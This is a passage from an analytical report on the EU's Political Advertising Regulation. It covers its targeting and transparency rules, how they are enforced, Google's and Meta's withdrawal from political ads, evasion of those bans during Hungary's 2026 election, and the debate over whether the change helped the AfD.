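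The ban on sensitive profiling overlaps with Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, which already forbids online platforms to show advertisements based on profiling with special categories of data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, confirmed in the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), adopted in September 2026, that this applies even where the GDPR would allow the processing. Article 26(3) covers commercial as well as political advertisements, but the Political Advertising Regulation also applies to parties, consultancies and publishers that are not platforms. For a company like Meta, the bigger changes were therefore the requirements to obtain separate consent and to use data collected directly from the user.

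### Finding young parents who care about climate policy

If a party wants to reach young parents in one city who care about climate policy, only some ways of finding them are lawful.

| Method | Lawful under Article 18? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Place the same advertisement for every reader beside a local news site's article on safe cycling to school | Yes | The article attracts the audience, so nobody needs personal data to select it |
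| Send all newsletter subscribers the same message | Yes | The exemption for subscribers applies |
| Ask people for their age, city and whether they have children, with separate explicit consent to targeted political advertising | Yes | The party collected the data itself, and none of it is sensitive |
| Buy a list of new parents from a baby shop | No | The party did not collect the data from them |
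| Select users whom a platform has labelled as interested in climate policy | No | The label probably reveals a political opinion |
| Advertise to the whole city and let the platform learn which users respond | Only for users who have consented, and without sensitive profiling | This is an ad-delivery technique |

A party might ask about people's interest in climate policy on its own form and get consent to use the answer, but an opinion on climate policy is probably a political opinion. Using it to sort people automatically would then risk breaching the ban on profiling with special categories of data. Recital 77 mentions consent-based targeting only for data outside those categories, which suggests that legislators wanted to exclude targeting of this kind, although it could be argued that selecting people by an answer they gave is not profiling because it does not evaluate or predict anything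 about them. The safer approach is to select young parents and put the climate policy in the message.

On a strict reading of the Regulation, a platform that uses IP addresses to limit an advertisement to one city also needs its users' consent, because it is processing their personal data. A local newspaper does not need to locate its readers this way, because most of them live in the city.

In letters dated 24 September 2026, Berlin's data protection authority found that the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens and Left had processed data unlawfully under the GDPR in their Facebook campaigns for the 2021 federal election. According to noyb, the privacy group that had complained, the authority reprimanded the parties because they had no legal basis, such as consent, for targeting people by political interest. Rijo (2026) notes in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR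 with Facebook targeting* that noyb published only the first page of each letter, so the authority's full reasoning is not public. The Political Advertising Regulation would now prohibit such a campaign even with consent, because it bans profiling based on sensitive data.

### Cambridge Analytica's method under Article 18

The Regulation covers advertising in the EU or directed at its citizens, so Article 18 would not have protected the American voters in Cambridge Analytica's files. The Regulation would have covered the same method had the firm used it in a European election, with data on quiz-takers and their Facebook friends that it obtained from Aleksandr Kogan's company.

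Cambridge Analytica would have failed the first condition because it did not collect the data from the voters. It would also have failed the second, because neither the quiz-takers nor their friends had explicitly agreed to the use of their data for political advertising.

The ban on sensitive profiling would have covered only part of the firm's method. Personality traits such as openness and extraversion are not in themselves special categories of personal data. The firm also had scores for party leaning, which do reveal political opinions. If it had dropped those scores and targeted voters by personality alone, the first two conditions would have been the main restrictions.

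A party could therefore probably still use psychological targeting if it did so openly. It could put a personality quiz on its own website, ask for separate explicit consent, and show anxious and outgoing people different advertisements. It would have to ensure the quiz scores did not reveal anything sensitive, such as a mental illness. Few voters might agree, but the Regulation does not ban it. The full ban that the EDPS wanted would probably have covered it, at least where the party inferred personality from online behaviour.

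### Labels, notices and foreign sponsors

The disclosure rules apply to political advertisements in any medium, including newspapers and television, whether or not they are targeted. Under Article 11, each advertisement must carry a label stating that it is political, who sponsored it, who ultimately controls the sponsor, which vote or legislation it concerns, and whether the campaign used targeting or ad-delivery techniques. The label must also include or lead to a transparency notice.

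Under Article 12, the notice adds the amount paid, whether the money came from public or private sources and from inside or outside the EU, the dates of publication and, where feasible, the number of views. If the publisher cannot promptly complete or correct the information, it must withdraw the advertisement.

Van Drunen points out that a weakness of these rules is that nobody has a strong duty to check everything. Sponsors must tell the truth about who they are and whether their advertisement is political. Publishers must verify some details, such as the amounts and the reach, but for much of the rest they need only act on obvious errors.

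Article 19 also requires campaigns that use targeting to publish their targeting policy and the results of a yearly assessment of the risks to people's rights. With each advertisement, they must explain which groups they targeted, what kinds of personal data they used and why they chose those criteria. They must also disclose whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the advertisement, and give meaningful information about its role. Article 19 does not require them to disclose that a language model wrote the text, and it does not apply to a generic AI-written message shown to everyone.

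Article 5 restricts foreign sponsors in the last three months before an election or referendum. Providers may then sell advertising about the vote only to EU citizens, foreign residents who may vote in it, and organisations established in the EU that are not under foreign control. Sponsors declare for themselves that they qualify. The Regulation does not impose this restriction at other times, although member states may set stricter rules.

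### Who enforces the rules

National data protection authorities enforce the limits on targeting and the disclosure duties in Article 19, while the EDPS does so for EU institutions. Member states choose which bodies, such as media regulators or electoral authorities, enforce the other rules. For online platforms and other intermediaries, the national coordinator for the Digital Services Act organises enforcement. The Commission has the small role of checking whether the largest platforms and search engines meet their duties towards the European repository, the planned public database of political advertisements.

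Enforcement is split because the regulation has two legal bases. The EU adopted the transparency rules under its power to regulate the single market, and the targeting rules under its power to protect personal data. Independent authorities already supervised data protection and could impose fines under the GDPR, so the legislators extended those powers to the targeting rules in Articles 18 and 19. For the other rules, they set a separate maximum fine of 6 per cent of the sponsor's or provider's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover.

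The GDPR maximum is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a large platform faces a lower maximum fine for illegal targeting than for a missing label. A small party with an annual budget of €10 million would instead risk up to €20 million for illegal targeting but at most €600,000, or 6 per cent of its budget, for a missing label, although any fine must be proportionate. The two maximums are equal at a turnover of about €333 million.

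Enforcement may come too late to affect a vote. The Regulation treats breaches of its main rules in the last month before a vote as particularly serious, and recital 94 urges data protection authorities to use their urgent procedures. But the Berlin authority took more than three years to decide on noyb's complaints, and Germany held another federal election in the meantime.

### What the Board's guidelines must settle

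The EDPB must prepare guidelines to help data protection authorities apply the Regulation. According to the EDPB's *Stakeholder event on political advertising* (2026), the guidelines were in its 2024–2025 work programme. It was still gathering information from companies and other interested parties at an online event on 27 March 2026, more than five months after the rules took full effect.

For that event, the EDPB (2026) prepared a discussion paper with eight questions, several of them basic. The EDPB asked how companies distinguish permitted personalisation from prohibited profiling, how they obtain explicit consent, what alternatives they offer people who refuse, and how they explain their use of AI to voters.

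Another question was who counts as the controller when parties, advertising firms and publishers work together. This affects the common campaign technique in which a party collects email addresses with proper consent and uploads them to a platform, which must then match them with data it collected itself. Recital 52 suggests that the party and the platform would often be joint controllers, but it does not explain whether one consent could cover both sets of data.

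The guidelines do not appear to have been published by early December 2026, so parties and publishers have had to interpret these conditions themselves.

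## The Regulation in practice since October 2025

Google and Meta, the two dominant sellers of online political advertising in the EU, stopped selling it there shortly before the Regulation applied in full on 10 October 2025. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and stopped on 22 September 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced its decision in July 2025 and stopped on 6 October. Politicians can still post on these services, but they can't pay to reach more people. The limits on targeting have therefore applied to little advertising on the platforms that campaigns used most, and most of the evidence from the first year is about what campaigns did instead.

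### Why Google and Meta left

Google's stated reasons mostly concerned the scope of the law. Writing for the company in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024) argued that the definition of political advertising could cover so many issues that Google could not reliably identify the advertisements at scale. Google also lacked reliable data on local and regional elections in the 27 member states, and it expected key technical guidance only months before the deadline. It had already stopped running political advertising in France, Canada and Brazil for similar reasons.

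Meta objected mainly to the limits on targeting and delivery. According to Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company had to choose between leaving and offering "an advertising product which doesn't work for advertisers or users", with no guarantee that regulators would accept it.

The breadth of the definition is unlikely to have been Meta's main problem. Since 2018 Meta had already required anyone advertising on "social issues" to prove their identity, and its EU ban goes well beyond the Regulation. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based group, noted in *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025), the first of its three monitoring reports, that Meta now refuses advertisements on subjects such as crime, health, immigration and the economy.

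The definition was a bigger change for Google, which had previously applied its special rules only to a narrow class of election advertisements. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) bans political advertising "as defined under EU Regulation 2024/900", so the company still has to recognise the advertisements it had said it could not reliably identify. But the ban spares it from collecting each sponsor's details and publishing a transparency notice.

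### Issue campaigns and the Commission's guidelines

Many civil society groups shared Google's worry about the definition. Because it extends to legislation, a charity that pays to promote its view of a bill could be publishing a political advertisement. *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports fears that a broad reading could hinder advocacy groups and catch companies that support a social cause. In *A Regulation Without a Market*, the European Partnership for Democracy wants civil society groups' issue campaigns and fundraising left out of the law where they pose no risk to elections.

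But these groups did not welcome the withdrawal. *Google’s Political Advertising Ban in Europe Will Restrict Political Discourse Online*, a joint statement by Liberties and other organisations, warned that Google's decision would significantly restrict citizens' access to diverse political debate.

The Commission published guidelines on 8 October 2025. Bressanelli and Bernardi explain that the guidelines confirm that a message from someone other than a political actor counts as political advertising only if it is both "liable" and "designed" to have an influence, so an advertisement that merely happens to affect an election does not qualify. Publishers must look for a "clear and substantive link" to politics before publication.

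This should protect a charity's routine awareness campaign, but Bressanelli and Bernardi still found the criteria for issue advertisements hard to apply. The European Board for Media Services, which brings together national media regulators, had suggested that before a vote each country list the topics that count as political. A government could manipulate such a list, for example by adding its critics' causes. The guidelines also came too late to influence the decisions of Google and Meta, which had left the market 16 days and two days earlier, respectively.

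Whether the companies could have complied depends on what kind of advertising they would have had to offer. Bressanelli and Bernardi report doubts that a company with Google's resources would have been unable to identify the advertisements, and they describe the withdrawal as a way of avoiding risk. The responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, told the Parliament in March 2026 that the Regulation does not ban political advertising. Both companies could still lawfully show the same advertisement to everyone, without using personal data to choose the audience. EPD urged them to consider advertising that does not rely on tracking and profiling.

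Such a product could work for a national party, but a candidate for a town council needs to reach one town, and a platform may need its users' consent to show an advertisement only there. Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising, emphasises these candidates in *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*. Someone standing in a local election in Poland or Spain could previously reach the relevant voters for a few hundred zlotys or euros, without a videographer or much charisma. The companies could probably have complied, but the resulting product would have been worth less to them and to small campaigns.

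### Hungary's election of April 2026

The Hungarian parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 was the first major test of campaigning without paid political advertising on Google and Meta. Fidesz, then the governing party, had more to lose from the companies' bans than any of its rivals. *The Houdini Ads*, a report by the European disinformation research network EDMO, found that government-affiliated actors paid 87 per cent of the 4.1 billion forints (about €10.6 million) spent on Google and Meta advertisements in the first nine months of 2025.

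Liberties followed the campaign in three reports for the Commission. They draw mainly on the work of Hungarian journalists and the research institute Political Capital, which searched Meta's public advertising library for pages linked to parties and candidates. The main counts were as follows:

| Advertiser | Period | Advertisements | Share Meta classified as political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages promoting Bence Tuzson, justice minister and candidate | 9 October 2025 to 26 January 2026 | 1,257 | 4% |
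| 20 pages affiliated with Fidesz | 1 January to 11 February 2026 | 456 | 31% by 13 February, 71% by 16 February |
| National Resistance Movement (NEM), a pro-government group | 6 October 2025 to late March 2026 | 183 | 84% |

The shares vary so much partly because Meta usually judged the content of each advertisement and ignored who had placed it. The pages promoting Tuzson looked like lifestyle, entertainment or local news outlets. Candidates avoided party slogans and promoted government policies or their work in the constituency. Liberties points out in the second *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (March 2026) that Meta had verified many of these candidates before the ban and could have blocked their pages. The English version of Meta's policy covers any advertisement by or about a candidate, but the Hungarian version can be read as covering only advertisements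 that aim to influence an election. Meta's decisions were closer to the narrower reading.

Even the high figure for NEM does not mean that the ban worked, because Meta classified many of the advertisements only after they had reached a large audience. NEM then resubmitted removed advertisements with small changes, according to the third *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), which covers the official campaign. Meta took down individual advertisements but did not stop NEM from placing more. Another Facebook profile, created on 30 March with a Russian businessman's photograph, spent about €5,000 on at least 34 advertisements within days. These reportedly reached 6.8 million users, but that figure may count some people several times, since Hungary has fewer than 10 million people.

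The bans also made it harder to see who was targeting whom. Meta published no spending or targeting figures for advertisements it did not classify as political. One page, "Not Our War", used AI-generated videos to spread fear of war and aimed its advertisements at five municipalities in Tuzson's constituency. Nobody has publicly identified who ran it. By mid-February Meta had removed 15 of the page's 129 advertisements, reportedly for violent images rather than political content. A transparency notice would have had to name the sponsor and disclose any targeting.

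Some campaigns began collecting personal data themselves. In its first report, Liberties described more than 620 advertisements for the Digital Civic Circles, a network aligned with the government, many of which ran after the ban. The advertisements invited people to join local groups and led them to forms that asked for personal data. Article 18 gives campaigns a reason to collect data this way, although they would still need consent to use it for targeting.

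Liberties concludes that the bans did not reduce online attempts to influence voters, but the evidence does not establish this. The researchers were looking for violations, mostly by known pro-government advertisers, and nobody measured the total amount of paid political content before and after October 2025. According to Political Capital, NEM has spent at least 73 million forints (about €200,000) since the ban. Other advertisers' spending is unknown, but the total may well have fallen far below its earlier level.

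The reports show that the bans were easy to evade and that the evasion was one-sided. Over six weeks, Fidesz pages ran 456 advertisements, while the opposition party Tisza ran none and the Democratic Coalition ran one. Opposition parties had also spent little before the ban, so compliance does not fully explain why they ran so few.

Much less is known about other platforms. Liberties found no comparable evidence of evasion on YouTube, but Google deletes advertisements from its public database after stopping them for breaking the rules, so any evasion would have been hard to find. TikTok, which had banned political advertising long before the Regulation, has an unreliable search tool. One Fidesz candidate got around TikTok's ban by promoting a campaign video through the account of a civil association she had founded, and reached more than 200,000 users.

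### Lost archives and advertisements that still appear

When Google left the market, it also closed its archive of past political advertisements in the EU. 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries* reported that Liz Carolan, an Irish writer on technology and politics, noticed the change on 28 September 2025. Carolan wrote in The Irish Times' *Deletion of Jim Gavin ads shows we can’t rely on big tech* (2025) that the companies' archives had let researchers analyse two Irish general elections, two sets of local and European elections, and several referendums.

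Some of the material that Carolan described as deleted stayed in Google's general advertising database, where it is much harder to find. Political Capital found that Google had moved 60 to 70 per cent of the major Hungarian parties' advertisements from the previous year into categories such as "Home & Garden". The database later listed some advertisements as having ended on 22 September, although Hungarian media had seen them running after that date. Meta merged its political archive into its general library but kept most of the older advertisements visible.

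Carolan had also predicted that some advertisements would get past the new bans. Google and Facebook banned advertisements for Ireland's abortion referendum in 2018, but Google's system still placed campaign advertisements on The Guardian's website in the final days before the vote. The prediction held for Meta. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported in September that Irish politicians' advertisements were still running, and that Meta rejects advertisements that break its rules when someone alerts it to them. This kind of enforcement depends on outsiders finding the advertisements, which the companies have made harder.

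The bans have also stopped advertisements that the Regulation allows. Many newspapers sell advertising space on their websites through Google Ad Manager. NewsBrands Ireland, which represents Irish newspapers, told the Commission that Google's policy keeps most political advertisements out of that system. A newspaper's software may therefore be unable to deliver a party's advertisement beside a local news article, even if the advertisement is untargeted. In France, Meta's ban halted promotional campaigns by news outlets. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that a single advertisement flagged by Meta's system can paralyse an outlet's whole account.

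### Whether the withdrawal helped the AfD

Saxony-Anhalt was one of three German states that held elections in September 2026. Who Targets Me argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (9 September 2026) that the end of online political advertising "probably helped shape the result" there in favour of the far-right AfD (Alternative for Germany). German parties and other political actors spent around €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the federal election of February 2025. The AfD spent about €385,000 of that, or 2.75 per cent. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats each spent about five times as much.

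On these figures, the AfD's rivals lost access to paid advertising, which the AfD had barely used. Parties now rely mostly on unpaid reach, and Who Targets Me believes that platforms' algorithms favour emotional messages on subjects like immigration and crime, which suit the AfD. Unlike Fidesz in Hungary, German parties seem to have largely respected the bans. A few hundred advertisements mentioning the AfD, the Christian Democrats or the Social Democrats still appeared, but they reached few people and few came from official campaigns.

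The figures do not support a claim about the result in Saxony-Anhalt. They cover the whole of Germany in an earlier election, and the linked data run from 1 November to 24 February. Who Targets Me does not compare Saxony-Anhalt with a similar state where advertising continued, or estimate how many votes the missing advertisements would have changed. The experiments on political messages give no reason to assume that the number would have been large. The AfD already had its advantage in unpaid reach while its rivals were still buying advertisements, so the bans cannot have created it.

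Who Targets Me extends its argument to other European far-right parties, but the broader claim is harder to defend. Fidesz belongs to a far-right group in the European Parliament, and it spent more on social media advertising during the 2024 European election campaign than any other party in the EU. Effective bans would therefore have hurt Fidesz more than its opponents.

A week before Who Targets Me published its argument, Dachwitz (2026) also wrote that the AfD benefits from the bans, but he blamed the companies. *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* ("With their ban, Meta and Google are helping the AfD"), his commentary for the German site netzpolitik.org, describes the bans as a calculated attempt to make politicians want the old system back. He cites a memoir by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook employee, who writes that a senior colleague wanted politicians to depend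 on Facebook's advertising so that they would be reluctant to regulate the company. This is one person's account of a plan from 2014, and it does not prove why Meta withdrew in 2025.

The campaigners netzpolitik.org interviewed in the three states did not think political communication had become poorer. They had moved money to regional media and cinemas, and events and posters had become more important again. This weakens the argument that mainstream parties lost their main way of reaching voters. But the campaigners were also adapting their posts to what the algorithms promote, and Dachwitz fears that this draws every party towards the AfD's style and subjects.

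The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Who Targets Me thinks the EU should have limited the law to transparency and checks on advertisers, and that the platforms would then probably have kept running political ads. This prediction fits Meta's stated reasons better than Google's, since a law without targeting rules would still have needed a definition of political advertising. Dachwitz wants politicians to work on more democratic social media and stop asking when they can advertise on Google and Meta again.

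### The repository, enforcement and the review

The European repository would replace some of what the archives offered, though it does not yet work as the law intended. Publishers and researchers had expected it from April 2026, but on 9 April the Commission adopted only the technical rules, such as a common data format. A pilot version opened on 12 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that use of the pilot is voluntary and that publishers will not have to supply data until the official launch, for which the Commission has not set a date.

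After the launch, the largest platforms will have to add each political advertisement as soon as they publish it and keep it available for seven years after it stops running. Other online publishers will have 72 hours to add theirs. Bressanelli and Bernardi argue, as does Liberties, that advertisements that appear despite a platform's ban must go into the repository too. If the Commission agrees, prohibiting political advertising will not fully exempt a company from the Regulation.

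Paid influencers may be another gap. In its second report, Liberties assumed that most would not have to submit their posts to the repository because they count as small businesses. But the small-business exemptions that Bressanelli and Bernardi describe cover record-keeping, periodic reports and some deadlines, not the repository, so influencers who publish political advertisements may have to submit them.

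National enforcement is uneven. Hungary had no authority in charge of the Regulation during its election campaign and no rules on penalties, so campaigns that hid their political advertising faced no penalty under the Regulation's transparency rules. When Mérték, a Hungarian media policy group, asked about the authority and the penalties in a freedom of information request, the justice ministry answered in January 2026 that it "does not process data" on these matters.

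Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, adopted its rules on 9 October 2025, one day before the deadline. The electoral commission oversees most political advertising, the media regulator oversees online platforms, and the data protection authority oversees targeting. A year later, the electoral commission's chief executive told the Irish Independent that the commission was examining "issues specific to Ireland’s implementation" (quoted in the blog post *Transparency rules around political advertising in Ireland*, WorldbyStorm, 2026). Politicians' newspaper notices must now carry a QR code linking to the transparency notice.

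The Regulation sets maximum fines for breaches of the transparency rules but no minimum, so companies could choose to establish themselves in a lenient country. Irish authorities can add up to €1,000 for each day a breach continues, which is trivial for a large platform. Bressanelli and Bernardi mention no penalty under the Regulation in their May 2026 briefing.

The Commission has more power over the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. Its non-binding 2024 election guidelines advise platforms that ban political advertising to enforce the ban properly. Liberties has asked the Commission to examine whether Meta did so in Hungary. There is a precedent for action on advertising data, since the first fine under the Act, €120 million for X, was partly for failings in the company's advertising archive.

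The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers some persuasion that the Regulation does not. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote. Tools that only help to organise a campaign are exempt. A chatbot that a campaign built to win over voters would probably count as high-risk even if it used no personal data. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the Act and of new transparency rules began on 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on the same day, but in negotiations still under way in May, the Parliament and the Council both favoured 2 December 2027, which would be after the French presidential election that spring.

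According to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026), McGrath's meeting with stakeholders in Brussels on 4 November was meant to review early experience with the Regulation, improve legal clarity and make compliance easier. EPD had warned against using a review as a pretext to "simplify" the rules at the expense of digital rights.

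Article 27 requires a formal review within two years of a European election. EPD found it unclear whether the election of June 2024 counts, since most of the rules did not yet apply. If it does, the review was due by mid-2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. If the 2029 election is the first that counts, the review may not come until 2031.
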